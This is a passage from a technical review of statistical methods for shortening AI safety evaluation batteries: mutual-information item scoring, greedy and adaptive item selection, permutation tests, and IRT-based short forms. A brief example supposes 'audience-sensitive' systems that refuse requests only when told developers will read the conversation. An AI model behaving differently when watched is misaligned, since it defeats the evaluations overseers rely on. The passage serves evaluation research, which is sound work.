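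Dividing by the actual entropy of the classes avoids the problem. Chen, Liu and Xu (2018) proposed a coefficient for a whole test in *Mutual Information Reliability for Latent Class Analysis*. It runs from 0 to 1 and extends McFadden's pseudo R-squared, which measures the proportion by which a model's predictors reduce uncertainty about an outcome. For latent classes, this proportion is the mutual information divided by $H(C)$. The worked item has a value of 0.26. The coefficient suits both fixed tests and adaptive ones, which choose each item according to the earlier responses. An evaluator could calculate it for the full and shortened batteries to see how much the cuts have reduced the ability to classify systems.

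There is no standard value at which to stop cutting items. In *On a General Theoretical Framework of Reliability*, Liu, Pek and Maydeu-Olivares (2024) treat mutual information as one of several ways to measure how closely test scores follow the underlying trait. They doubt that a universal cutoff is possible. A value of 0.8 means different things on different measures, and the same amount of error can be harmless in one use of a test and serious in another.

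### A ranking of 50 personality items

The clearest published example of ranking items this way uses a personality test for people. *Mixture models for data with unknown distributions* (Newman, 2025) extended the class-counting sampler described earlier to numerical data. One of the paper's data sets contained 10,000 people's answers to 50 statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The test's designers wrote ten statements for each of the "Big Five" traits: extroversion, neuroticism, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness.

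The sampler favoured about 26 classes. Newman then sorted the answers into three overlapping ranges, calculated each statement's mutual information with the classes, and averaged the result over the sampler's steps. The five most informative statements were "I get upset easily", "I start conversations", "I change my mood a lot", "I feel comfortable around people" and "I keep in the background". All five concern neuroticism or extroversion. Most statements about conscientiousness and openness ranked in the bottom half.

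The last two traits may be less valid descriptions of personality. But the test presented its statements in groups of five, always in the order extroversion, neuroticism, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness, which is also the order in which the traits rank. Newman also suggests, therefore, that people may have answered the later statements in each group less carefully. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because careless answers and irrelevant statements both lower mutual information.

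AI batteries have the same ambiguity. An item can score low because it is irrelevant to the classes, or because its judge is unreliable, its prompt is confusing or its tools are broken. The last three problems are reasons to repair the item. Rescoring a sample of the responses by hand should show whether the judge is unreliable.

Newman suggested that such a ranking could help simplify future tests, but did not shorten this one or check how well a shorter version would classify people. None of the openness statements scored highly, but even these seemed to Newman too informative to remove altogether.

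High scores can also mislead if the strongest division in the data is not the one the evaluator wanted, as with the refusal and oversight items earlier. Holopainen and colleagues encountered this problem when using mutual information for a different purpose, to separate students who rushed through questions in the PISA mathematics test from those who tried. They looked for the response-time cutoff that shared the most information with whether the answer was correct. They warn that this cutoff may instead mark a different boundary, such as one between quick, weak students and slow, strong ones, so they restrict the search to short response times.

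### How the score differs from Fisher information

Methods based on IRT usually rank items by Fisher information, so it is important to know when the two measures would keep the same items. In the two-parameter IRT model, an item with discrimination $a$ has Fisher information

$$J(\theta)=a^2P(\theta)\,[1-P(\theta)]$$

at ability $\theta$, where $P(\theta)$ is the probability of scoring 1. It is highest when $\theta$ equals the item's difficulty, where it reaches $a^2/4$. An item with a discrimination of 2 therefore peaks at 1, and one with a discrimination of 0.5 at about 0.06.

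An item's Fisher information varies with ability level. *Item response theory evaluation of the biomedical scale*, an analysis of a pain questionnaire, explains that a test can't be expected to measure people equally well at every level of a trait. An evaluator must therefore choose which ability levels matter before ranking items by Fisher information, whereas ranking them by mutual information requires choosing the classes and their shares.

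If the classes are points close together on a single trait, the two measures nearly agree. Mutual information is then approximately

$$I(Y;C)\approx\frac{J(\bar\theta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{2\ln 2}$$

bits, where $\bar\theta$ is the average ability and $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$ is the variance of ability between classes. Take two equal classes at abilities of −0.5 and 0.5, and an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The approximation gives 0.045 bits and the exact formula 0.044. The variance is the same for every item, so both measures put the items in the same order.

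The agreement fails once the classes are far apart. With classes at −3 and 3, the approximation gives 1.62 bits for the same item, but the true figure is 0.72, and a response scored 0 or 1 can provide at most 1 bit. The order of the items can also change. A second item, with difficulty 2 and discrimination 3, has less than a tenth of the first item's Fisher information at an ability of 0. But it provides more mutual information, 0.86 bits, because the higher class nearly always passes it and the lower class almost never does. Fisher information at 0 measures how well an item distinguishes a system at 0 from one at 0.1, which doesn't matter if every system is near −3 or 3.

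A bigger difference arises when systems at both extremes get the same result. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* argues that this is common for propensities, because too little of a tendency can cause failure as well as too much. One of its examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, $15. A very risk-averse system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so both fail.

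The paper models such items by multiplying a rising curve by a falling one:

$$P(\theta)=A\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b_l)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(b_u-\theta)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the propensity, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the range in which a system tends to succeed, and $A$ raises the peak to 1. The paper also makes the curve steeper for narrow ranges. With these adjustments, a starting discrimination of 1, and limits of −1 and 1, a system at 0 always succeeds, while systems at −3 and 3 each succeed about 0.5% of the time.

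If the cohort consists of a reckless class at −3 and an over-cautious class at 3, this item has zero mutual information with the classes. Its Fisher information at the upper limit is about 2.4, more than twice the peak of an ordinary item with a discrimination of 2. Adding a balanced class at 0, with all three classes equally large, raises the mutual information to 0.89 of a possible 1.58 bits. The item then identifies balanced systems very well but still does not distinguish reckless systems from over-cautious ones.

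An evaluator who fitted the ordinary two-parameter model to this three-class cohort would reach the opposite conclusion, that the item is uninformative. In that model, the probability of success must either rise or fall along the whole trait. Here it does neither, so the fitted curve is flat, with discrimination close to zero, and the item appears to have no Fisher information anywhere. Pruning by Fisher information would then drop an item that pruning by mutual information would keep. The error comes from the shape of the fitted curve, since the two-sided curve gives the item plenty of Fisher information.

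It would also help to record the chosen option in the response table. The reckless and over-cautious systems both score 0 but choose different options, so the item would then separate those two classes almost perfectly.

Romero and colleagues largely avoided the difficulty in their battery of 28 propensities, which builds on the same model. They wrote each item to distinguish two neighbouring levels on a scale from −3 to 3. An item that separates −3 from −2, for example, has a target range of −2 to 3. None of their items is meant to detect systems at both extremes, so an ordinary rising or falling curve should describe each one. Half of the curves should rise with the propensity and half should fall, so an evaluator using the two-parameter model must allow negative discriminations or reverse the scoring of half the items.

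### Which classes an item separates

When there are more than two classes, items with equal scores may separate different classes. *Sparse Latent Class Analysis for Dichotomous Responses* (Xu, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with six items and four classes. The last column below is an addition to that example and shows each item's mutual information, assuming the classes are equally large.

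| Item | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.24 |

Items 2 and 3 have the same score, but item 2 separates classes 1 and 2 from classes 3 and 4, while item 3 separates classes 1 and 3 from classes 2 and 4. An evaluator who kept only the two top scorers, items 1 and 5, could no longer distinguish class 1 from class 2, because members of those classes respond identically to both. Only items 3 and 6 separate them, and these rank third or lower. (Items can also duplicate each other's information, which individual scores don't show either.)

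A real table is harder to read, because random variation gives every class a slightly different estimated probability on every item. Xu and colleagues developed a procedure to find which differences the data support. For each item, it starts with a separate probability for every class, merges the most similar probabilities one step at a time, and stops according to a stricter version of BIC. Merged classes share one probability on that item, so the item doesn't separate them.

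They applied it to a health survey in which 737 people answered 56 questions about difficulties with work, family, friends and leisure. BIC selected eight classes, the largest number they tried. Seven items had three distinct probabilities, 38 had four and 11 had five, so no item separated all eight classes.

The classes mostly ran from mild to severe, with the average probability of reporting a severe difficulty rising from 5% in the first class to 98% in the last. But neighbouring classes also differed in the kind of difficulty. In class 2 the problems began with work and family roles, and in class 3 with friends and leisure. Those classes made up only 8.6% and 7.5% of the sample, so a question that only distinguished them from each other would have a low score. Dropping all such questions would make the two groups look the same, even though their problems differ.

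An evaluator can avoid this by scoring each item separately for every pair of classes, treating the two classes as equally large and ignoring the rest. Eight classes make 28 pairs. Before dropping an item, the evaluator checks that the remaining items can still separate the same pairs well. This takes little extra work, since the fitted model already supplies all the probabilities.

The merging procedure may not transfer to AI safety data. In simulations with 64 items and eight classes, it chose the wrong number of probabilities for an average of 2.7 items with 500 respondents, and for 0.7 with 750. AI cohorts are much smaller, and their batteries are much longer. Xu and colleagues say they designed the method for samples much larger than the number of items, and that it may not work well otherwise.

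### Scores that arise by chance

All the scores so far assume that the evaluator knows the true probabilities, but in practice these are estimates. Putting the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information gives too high a figure on average, as *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) notes. Even if an item is unrelated to the classes, the proportion scoring 1 will differ a little from class to class by chance. Any such difference produces a positive score, and because scores are never negative, these errors can't cancel out.

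Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, studied this error in recordings of nerve cells, where it was occasionally as large as the quantity being measured. For $K$ classes, $R$ possible responses and $N$ systems, the main part of the average excess is

$$\frac{(K-1)(R-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

bits, a result they trace to Miller in 1955. With three classes, responses scored 0 or 1, and 192 systems (the size of the largest cohort in the safety study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues), it comes to 0.0075 bits. That seems negligible beside the 0.275 bits of the worked item.

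The average is misleading for an evaluator with thousands of items, who is looking at the highest scores. For an item unrelated to the classes, the estimated score multiplied by $2N\ln 2$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $(K-1)(R-1)$ degrees of freedom. With three classes and two possible responses, the chance that such an item scores above $t$ bits is then $2^{-Nt}$. Among 5,000 unrelated items, one should exceed $\log_2(5000)/192$, or about 0.06 bits, which is more than eight times the average. A cutoff of 0.02 bits would keep about 350 of the 5,000.

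These figures are calculated for 192 independent systems. If near copies made the cohort equivalent to 50 independent systems, the highest-scoring noise item would score about 0.25 bits, almost as much as the item in the worked example.

Subtracting the average excess from every score doesn't help with ranking, because it lowers the scores of all items with the same number of response options by the same amount. It can also be wrong for the items that matter most for safety. Panzeri and Treves point out that their simple formula overstates the error when some classes never give one of the responses. Suppose the cautious and permissive classes never fail an item and the dangerous class sometimes does. Panzeri and Treves's fuller formula then gives an average excess of zero, so subtracting 0.0075 bits would lower the item's score to correct an error it doesn't have.

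A permutation test measures more directly how high an item could score by chance. The evaluator shuffles the class labels among the systems, which breaks any real connection between class and response, and recalculates every item's score. After a thousand shuffles, the evaluator counts how often an item's shuffled scores match or exceed its real one. The test does not need the chi-squared approximation, which is unreliable when only a few systems fail an item. Systems that are near copies of each other should be kept together in the shuffle, because separating them makes the test underestimate the scores that chance can produce.

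With thousands of items, some will beat their own shuffled scores by luck. A stricter rule is to record the highest score of any item in each shuffle and keep only the items whose real scores exceed 95% of these maximums. For 5,000 items, three classes and 192 independent systems, that threshold is about 0.086 bits, slightly more than a perfect detector of a class with a 1% share could score. The stricter rule is suitable for claiming that an item is informative but poor for deciding which items to delete, because failing it shows only that the cohort is too small to tell whether the item is informative.

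Panzeri and Treves criticise a related procedure, which subtracts the shuffled score from the real one to correct for the excess that arises by chance. If some classes never give a particular response, shuffling spreads that response across all the classes, which makes the correction too large. This objection does not apply to the permutation test, which is used only to judge whether chance alone could produce the score.

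The evaluator can also check the scores on held-out systems, by fitting the classes and picking the items on half of the cohort, then scoring the chosen items again on the other half. With 96 systems in each half, the best of 5,000 noise items would score about 0.13 bits in the first half and, on average, 0.015 bits in the second. An item with a real connection to the classes should mostly keep its score. Halving the sample makes every estimate noisier, so it helps to swap the halves and average the results.

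A better held-out estimate measures how well the class probabilities from the first half predict responses in the second. For each system in the second half, the evaluator takes the probability its class's estimate gave to the observed response, divides it by the pooled probability of that response, and averages the base-2 logarithms of these ratios. A noise item scores slightly below zero on average, so chance differences between classes are no longer counted as information. If a class never failed an item in the first half, its estimated probability of failure is zero, and a single failure in the second half would make the score minus infinity. Adding half a response to each count before calculating the probabilities prevents this.

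Neither check is fair if the item was used to assign systems to classes. A noise item used to fit the classes shifts them slightly towards its own random pattern, and shuffling the finished labels doesn't undo that. Fitting the classes on only a few dozen chosen items, as already suggested for large batteries, avoids this for all the other items. For each chosen item, the evaluator can refit the classes without it and score it against the new classes.

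## Choosing a set of items instead of the top of a list

The items with the highest individual scores don't always make the best short battery. Several items may score well because they separate the same classes, and each then adds little information beyond the others.

### How repeated items lose value

Suppose half of all systems are cautious and half permissive, and 80% of the cautious systems but only 20% of the permissive ones answer "yes" to an item. That item provides 0.28 bits of information about a system's class. A second item with the same probabilities, such as a rewording of the same request, adds 0.18 bits, a third 0.13, a fourth 0.10 and a fifth 0.07. The five together provide 0.76 bits, although their individual scores add up to 1.39, more than the initial 1 bit of uncertainty. These figures assume local independence, which is too optimistic for rewordings. If every system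 answers two wordings identically, the second adds nothing.

A ranked list ignores this overlap. For example, a battery might have to distinguish four equally large classes of system, which are either cautious or permissive and either respect or disregard oversight. It has ten refusal items, which cautious systems pass 90% of the time and permissive ones 10%, and ten oversight items, which systems that respect oversight pass 80% of the time and those that disregard it 20%. Each refusal item provides 0.53 bits of information about the class and each oversight item 0.28, so all ten refusal items come first in the list. But two refusal items together provide 0.74 bits, while one of each kind provides 0.81. All ten refusal items provide at most 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the class, because they don't measure whether a system respects oversight.

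The problem arises even with two classes. The information theorist Thomas Cover stated it in the title of a 1974 paper, *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best*. In an example of the kind Cover described, two classes are equally large, and cautious systems pass item A 75% of the time while permissive ones pass it 25% of the time. An evaluator who guesses the class from A alone is wrong 25% of the time. Cautious systems never fail item B and permissive ones fail it 45% of the time, so guesses from B alone are wrong 27.5% of the time. A is therefore the better single item. But two items like A still leave 25% of guesses wrong, because the evaluator can only guess at random when they disagree. One of each leaves 19% wrong, and two items like B leave 15%. Mutual information happens to rank B above A here, but it can also rank items misleadingly, as the refusal and oversight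 items show.

### Greedy selection

In principle, an evaluator could calculate the joint mutual information of every possible set and keep the best. But 5,000 items contain more than $10^{55}$ different sets of 20. The usual shortcut is greedy selection, which builds the set one item at a time:

1. Choose the item with the highest mutual information with the class.
2. For every remaining item, calculate how much it would add to the items already chosen.
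3. Add the item that contributes most, and repeat until the battery reaches its planned length or the next item adds too little to justify its cost.

The quantity in step 2 is the conditional mutual information. If $S$ is the set chosen so far, it is

$$I(Y_j;C\mid Y_S)=\sum_{y_S}P(y_S)\,I(Y_j;C\mid Y_S=y_S).$$

Each possible pattern of responses $y_S$ to the chosen items gives new class probabilities. The formula computes item $j$'s score using those probabilities instead of the class shares, then averages the score over the patterns.

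In the table of six items and four classes from Xu and colleagues, item 1 has the highest score, 0.41 bits, so greedy selection takes it first. It takes item 5 second, which adds 0.28 bits. Items 2 and 3 tie in the original ranking at 0.28 bits each, but item 2 separates the same pairs of classes as item 5, so it would now add only 0.14 bits, while item 3 would add 0.22. Greedy selection therefore takes item 3 third, which distinguishes class 1 from class 2.

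The evaluator should calculate these quantities from the fitted latent class model, because direct counts become too sparse as the set grows. Ten items scored 0 or 1 have 1,024 possible response patterns, so a cohort of 192 systems would leave most of them unobserved. Under local independence, the model gives the probability of every pattern. If a set has too many patterns to list, the evaluator can simulate systems from the model and average over them.

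Greedy selection can miss the best set, but Krause and Guestrin showed in 2005 that, when local independence holds, it captures at least 63% of the information in the best set of the same size. The proof relies on local independence to guarantee diminishing returns, meaning that an item never adds more information to a set than it would to a smaller set within it.

Suppose the best set has $k$ items. At any stage, adding all $k$ of them to the current set would close the whole gap between the current information and the best achievable. By diminishing returns, at least one of them would close $1/k$ of that gap if added alone. The greedy choice adds at least as much, so each step leaves at most a fraction $1-1/k$ of the gap. After $k$ steps, the remaining fraction is at most

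$$\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^k<\frac{1}{e}\approx 0.37.$$

The 63% guarantee is a worst case, and greedy sets are often much closer to the best. But it is relative to the best set of the same size, so if all the items are poor, 63% of the best may still be very little. It also covers only total information, so a set can satisfy it without providing any information about a very small class. Finally, the guarantee depends on the probabilities being correct. In practice they are estimates, so the finished set needs the same held-out checks as single items.

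The guarantee also assumes that all items cost the same. If a scenario with tools costs a hundred times as much as a short question, it makes sense to rank items by bits added per dollar, but the simple 63% guarantee no longer applies.

### Items that are informative only in pairs

Items can also be more informative together than separately, which is called synergy. Suppose a battery includes the same borderline request twice, once with a note that the developers will read the conversation and once without it. In a consistent class, half of the systems refuse both times and half comply both times. In an audience-sensitive class, half refuse only with the note and half refuse only without it. Half of each class refuses each item, so each item has zero mutual information with the class. But the pair identifies the class perfectly, because only audience-sensitive systems change their response.

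This cannot happen under local independence. An item with zero mutual information has the same response probabilities in every class. Under local independence, the probability of a pair of responses within a class is the product of their separate probabilities. For two such items, that product is also the same in every class, so the pair gives no information about the class. The example violates local independence because, within each class, one response determines the other.

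A standard latent class model assumes local independence, so it cannot represent synergy. If an evaluator scored the items using such a model with these two classes, both items would score zero, alone and together, and greedy selection would drop them. The model could instead describe the same systems with four classes, one for each pattern of two responses. Each item would then provide 1 bit, but the evaluator would lose the simple distinction between consistent and audience-sensitive systems.

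Treating a deliberately paired scenario as one item is safer, because the evaluator then keeps or drops the whole pair. Dropping only half would remove the comparison the pair was designed for. The combined item has four possible outcomes, or two if only a change in behaviour matters.

Local independence can also fail in the opposite direction, when items share a template or an earlier answer affects a later one. Suen (2022), in *A Comparison of Item Selection Methods and Stopping Rules*, notes that tests can then seem more precise than they are. Greedy selection then overestimates how much new information the second of two near-identical items adds, which is almost none. Grouping such items and limiting how many the battery takes from each group reduces the problem.

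### Choosing items by comparing statistical models

In the methods so far, the classes are fixed before selection starts. Dean and Raftery proposed a method in 2010 that chooses the items and the number of classes together. For each candidate item, it compares two statistical models by BIC. In one, the response depends on the class. In the other, it is unrelated to the class. The item joins the selected set $A$ if

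$$\mathrm{BIC}(A\cup\{j\})<\mathrm{BIC}(A)+\mathrm{BIC}_1(j),$$

where $\mathrm{BIC}_1(j)$ is the value for item $j$ alone with no classes. The procedure alternates between adding the item with the strongest support and removing the one with the weakest, and reconsiders the number of classes as it goes. It stops when neither kind of step improves the result.

This rule is closely related to a cutoff on mutual information. If the classes are clear and the new item hardly changes them, an item scored 0 or 1 joins when its score exceeds approximately

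$$\frac{(K-1)\ln N}{2N\ln 2}$$

bits. For three classes, that is 0.04 bits with 192 systems and 0.006 bits with 1,739 respondents. The score being compared is the ordinary one, with no deduction for what the other items already show, so the rule removes irrelevant items but keeps redundant ones. In a large sample the cutoff is so low that the rule keeps nearly every item related to the classes.

An Italian survey of nursing-home residents shows how much the choice of rule matters. Its 75 items covered topics such as memory, mobility, mood and nutrition. Bartolucci, Montanari and Pandolfi (2018), in *Item selection by Latent Class-based methods*, applied a version of Dean and Raftery's procedure to data from 1,739 patients. They added random starts and tried starting sets of 3 to 75 items. The best solution had 50 items and nine classes. When they repeated the procedure on 99 resampled data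 sets, the same 45 items were selected every time.

The rule kept every item on cognition, hearing and sight, and daily activities, but dropped 15 of the 21 on mood and behavioural disorders. The classes mostly reflected how impaired patients were in thinking and moving, and many of the behavioural items had little connection with those impairments. The same rule could remove most of the items on a topic from an AI battery.

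The same researchers had earlier chosen items by their direct effect on the classification. Bartolucci, Montanari and Pandolfi (2012), in *Item selection by an extended Latent Class model*, fitted five classes to 1,744 patients and repeatedly removed the item whose loss moved the fewest patients to another class. Removing six items reclassified nobody, removing 21 reclassified 0.5% of patients, and removing 50 reclassified 3.6%. This rule could therefore discard twice as many items as the BIC procedure, partly because it allows one item to substitute for another. The comparison is imperfect because the number of classes differed and the researchers measured the 3.6% on the same patients they used to choose the items.

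Fop, Smart and Murphy (2017), in *Variable Selection for Latent Class Analysis with Application to Low Back Pain*, changed Dean and Raftery's method so that it also removes redundant items. In their version, the rival statistical model predicts the response to the candidate item from the kept items, without also using the class. If the comparison favours this model, the candidate adds nothing useful about the class and is discarded. They also added a step that swaps a kept item for a discarded one, because the search may have discarded a good item while a weaker substitute was in the set.

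They tested the method on 425 patients with low back pain. Physiotherapists had assigned each patient to one of three types of pain and recorded which of 36 signs and symptoms the patient had. Agreement in the table below is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the physiotherapists' assignments and close to 0 for a match no better than chance.

| Selection method | Signs kept | Classes | Agreement |
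|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 5 | 0.50 |
| None, with three classes imposed | 36 | 3 | 0.82 |
| Dean and Raftery | 35 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Fop and colleagues, without swaps | 10 | 3 | 0.66 |
| Fop and colleagues, with swaps | 11 | 3 | 0.75 |

With 11 signs, the classes matched the physiotherapists' judgement for 387 of the 425 patients, or 91%. Much of the improvement over the full list came from finding three classes instead of five. Imposing three classes on all 36 signs gave even higher agreement, so the short list lost some accuracy.

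When three classes were imposed, the 25 discarded signs alone still agreed with the physiotherapists on 385 patients, almost as many as the 11 signs that the method kept. An AI evaluator could keep such discarded items in reserve, in case developers train their systems on the published ones.

These methods would be difficult to use directly on a large AI battery because they repeatedly refit the classes and the cohorts are small. In simulations with 500 to 1,500 respondents and at most 12 items, Fop and colleagues usually but not always recovered the correct set. A practical alternative is to remove most of the redundancy with greedy selection, then compare statistical models on the few dozen items that remain.

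### Choosing each item from the earlier responses

A fixed short form gives every system the same items, whereas an adaptive test chooses each item using the system's earlier responses. After each response, the evaluator updates the class probabilities, uses them to rescore the remaining items, and gives the system the most informative one. The test can stop when one class is sufficiently probable or when the entropy of the class probabilities is low enough. *Termination Rules for Variable-Length CD-CAT From the Information Theory Perspective* describes the entropy rule for diagnostic tests.

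In the example from Xu and colleagues, every system starts with item 1. Systems that score 1 are probably in class 4, and their best next item is item 6. For systems that score 0, it is item 5. These two-item tests provide 0.70 bits on average, against 0.69 for giving every system items 1 and 5. Adapting the test barely helps here because there are only six items and one chance to adapt. It is more useful when the item pool is large and systems differ widely.

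In 2007, Weissman proposed using mutual information to choose items for tests that classify people. Wang proposed it in 2013 for cognitive diagnosis, where the classes are skill profiles. Wang's method was meant for short tests. *High-Efficiency Response Distribution–Based Item Selection Algorithms* notes that researchers had mostly evaluated selection rules on fairly long tests of fixed length, although some uses need a result from a few items.

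Test length makes a large difference to such comparisons. In *New Item Selection Methods for Cognitive Diagnosis Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Kaplan, de la Torre and Barrada (2015) simulated people with different combinations of five skills and a pool of 1,240 items. They compared three selection rules, none of which was mutual information. One was an established rule that treats the current best guess about a person's skills as correct. The other two were new and take account of every skill profile that is still possible. One of the new rules, the GDI, chooses the item for which the chance of success varies most across those profiles.

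When items required every relevant skill and discriminated well, the established rule identified the whole profile correctly for 75% of people after ten items, while the new rules did so for 88% and 89%. All three exceeded 98% after 20 items and were effectively perfect after 40. When each skill contributed separately to success, the three rules performed about equally even after ten items. The established rule probably did worse early on in the first case because it relies on an early guess, which is often wrong, and so wastes some of the first few items.

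Item quality affected test length more than the choice of selection rule did. When items required every relevant skill and testing continued until one profile reached a probability of 95%, the GDI needed 7.2 items on average with the best pool and 19.5 with the worst. Switching from the established rule to the GDI saved only about two items in either pool.

In tests that sort people by cutoffs on a single trait, the choice of rule has mattered even less. *Effects of Item-Selection Criteria on Classification Testing* (2000) compared Fisher information, a Kullback–Leibler measure and a weighted log-odds ratio, and found very small differences under every condition. Suen simulated tests with several cutoffs, selecting items by their Fisher information at the person's estimated ability, at the nearest cutoff, or as a weighted sum over all cutoffs. The three methods performed similarly throughout.

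Mutual information has done better when a test measures several continuous traits at once. In the simulations of *Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2011), it improved overall accuracy and had the smallest errors over most of the range of traits. But choosing whichever item helps most immediately can be short-sighted, because an item may be more useful later in the test. In *Deep Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Li, Gibbons and Ročková (2026) trained a neural network on simulated tests to plan several items ahead. On a 57-item test of cognitive ability, the network reached the required precision after 11.2 items on average, compared with 12.6 for mutual information, the next-best method. Saving about one item in nine would matter for expensive scenarios, but it is probably not worth training a network if each item is a short question.

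None of these comparisons involved AI systems. They suggest that an evaluator should choose the item-selection rule carefully if the battery will have about ten items, and otherwise spend the effort on writing better items.

### Items that become informative during training

Adaptive selection is especially useful for testing snapshots of a system during training, because the system may change greatly between the first and last. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues developed an adaptive method for this purpose in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025). It uses Fisher information from item response theory (IRT), not mutual information with classes. They fitted a two-parameter IRT model to 102 systems' responses on each of six capability benchmarks, then tested between 61 and 94 snapshots of each of six other systems.

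One of the benchmarks was HellaSwag, which tests whether a system can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a training run in which ability rose steadily, and the most informative items shifted from very easy to very difficult. The method's selections shifted in the same way across real snapshots of OLMo1-7B. A fixed short form suited to the finished system would therefore contain many items that its early snapshots nearly always fail.

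The researchers compared their method with choosing items at random by checking how well a score on one benchmark predicted a system's rank on another that tests the same capability, and how much scores fluctuated between neighbouring snapshots.

| Method | Error in rank, 50 items | Fluctuation, 50 items | Error in rank, 500 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain accuracy | 15.2 | 19.1 | 9.1 | 10.2 |
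| Random items, IRT ability | 11.1 | 15.7 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, IRT ability | 8.8 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 4.9 |

With 50 items, scoring by IRT ability instead of accuracy accounted for most of the improvement in predicted rank, while adaptive selection accounted for most of the reduction in fluctuation. With 500 items, adaptive selection hardly improved the ranks but still halved the fluctuation, which makes it easier to tell whether a change between two snapshots is real. The number of items needed for a given precision also varied during OLMo1-7B's training, from about 20 at the start to more than 80 midway, so a test of fixed length would be too long for some snapshots or too short for others.

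They also found that a single ability scale for all six benchmarks, which they tried first, could hide a decline in truthfulness. Amber-6.7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, fell during training, but its estimated ability on the shared scale rose. The IRT model had given most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. Separate scales for each benchmark worked better. For the same reason, safety evaluators should be cautious about selecting items for oversight, deception and refusal on one common scale.

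Latent classes can raise the same problem. If training moves a system from one class to another, the items that best distinguish finished systems may not detect the move. The statistical model also becomes outdated as better systems appear. Hofmann and colleagues point out that an IRT model can't rank the difficulty of items that every system in its cohort failed, so evaluators need to update it.

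### Fixed and adaptive short forms

A fixed form gives every system the same items, so an evaluator can compare totals directly and see which responses changed after an update. In an adaptive test, two systems may have few items in common, so comparing them depends on the statistical model being right. The evaluator may also have no record of how the previous version behaved on an item that the new version fails. A fixed form is therefore better for regression testing, in which developers check that an update has not damaged earlier behaviour.

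Adaptive tests usually need fewer responses for the same precision, but they can take longer. If each scenario takes an hour, an evaluator can run all 50 scenarios of a fixed form at once and finish in about an hour. An adaptive test that needs only 20 of those scenarios has to run and score each one before choosing the next, which takes 20 hours. Choosing five at a time would cut that to four hours, but the test would adapt less often. The evaluator must also keep every scenario in the pool working, including those the test seldom uses. Adaptive testing is therefore most useful when responses are expensive and the results aren't urgent.

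Item exposure matters because developers may train on items they have seen, deliberately or by accident. A fixed form exposes all its items every time, while the rest of the pool stays unseen. An adaptive test spreads its choices over more of the pool, but often unevenly. Cheng and Liou (2002) report in *Computerized Adaptive Testing Using the Nearest-Neighbors Criterion* that rules which maximise information use some items far more often than others. In the simulations by Kaplan and colleagues where skills contributed separately, at least 92% of the selected items required a single skill, although such items made up 16% of the pool. The method of Hofmann and colleagues always starts with the same item.

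Evaluators can limit exposure by choosing at random among the few most informative items at each step, or by building several fixed forms from different items and rotating them. Rotation loses little information if the battery has as much redundancy as the list of back-pain signs. Evaluators can also combine the two designs by giving every system a fixed core of items and choosing the rest adaptively. They can then compare systems and versions directly on the core items, without relying on the statistical model's assumptions.

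## How far AI safety batteries have been shortened, and what was preserved

No published study appears to have shortened an AI battery by the mutual information between its items and latent classes, so the evidence comes from related criteria. Two teams shortened safety benchmarks in 2026 using Fisher information from item response theory (IRT). *DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) used the criterion closest to item–class mutual information, picking the items on which systems disagree most, but it shortened capability benchmarks. All three studies measured how well a short battery reproduces the scores or rankings of the full one, but none tested whether the short battery can still detect a rare and serious behaviour.

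### How few items are enough

Researchers shortened capability benchmarks first. tinyBenchmarks (2024) and metabench (2025) fitted IRT models to leaderboard results and kept 1–3% of the items. metabench started with 28,632 items from six benchmarks, according to Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. Safety benchmarks are harder to shorten in one respect, because the same tendency can raise a model's score on some of them and lower it on others.

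Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first asked how many traits their eight safety benchmarks measured. They estimated each system's ability on each benchmark, then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that would explain the correlations between these abilities. One trait explained 47% of the variance in abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (correlation 0.01) but moderately related to contextual harm (0.65). Some of their statistical criteria supported two traits rather than three, so the third is less certain.

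They then built a fixed 25-item test for each trait, choosing items with high Fisher information across the cohort's range of abilities. In each of 20 random splits, they chose the items using 75% of the systems and tested them on the other 25%. For comparison, they drew random sets of the same size, with the same number of items from each benchmark, and converted both sets of results into full scores in the same way. Any difference should come from the choice of items.

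| Trait | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The three tests together contain 75 items, about 1.5% of the usable suite. Choosing the items reduced the error by 24% for refusal strictness and 15% for truthfulness, but by only 3% for contextual harm. When the researchers put the same number of items into a single test for all eight benchmarks instead of three separate tests, the rank correlation for TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

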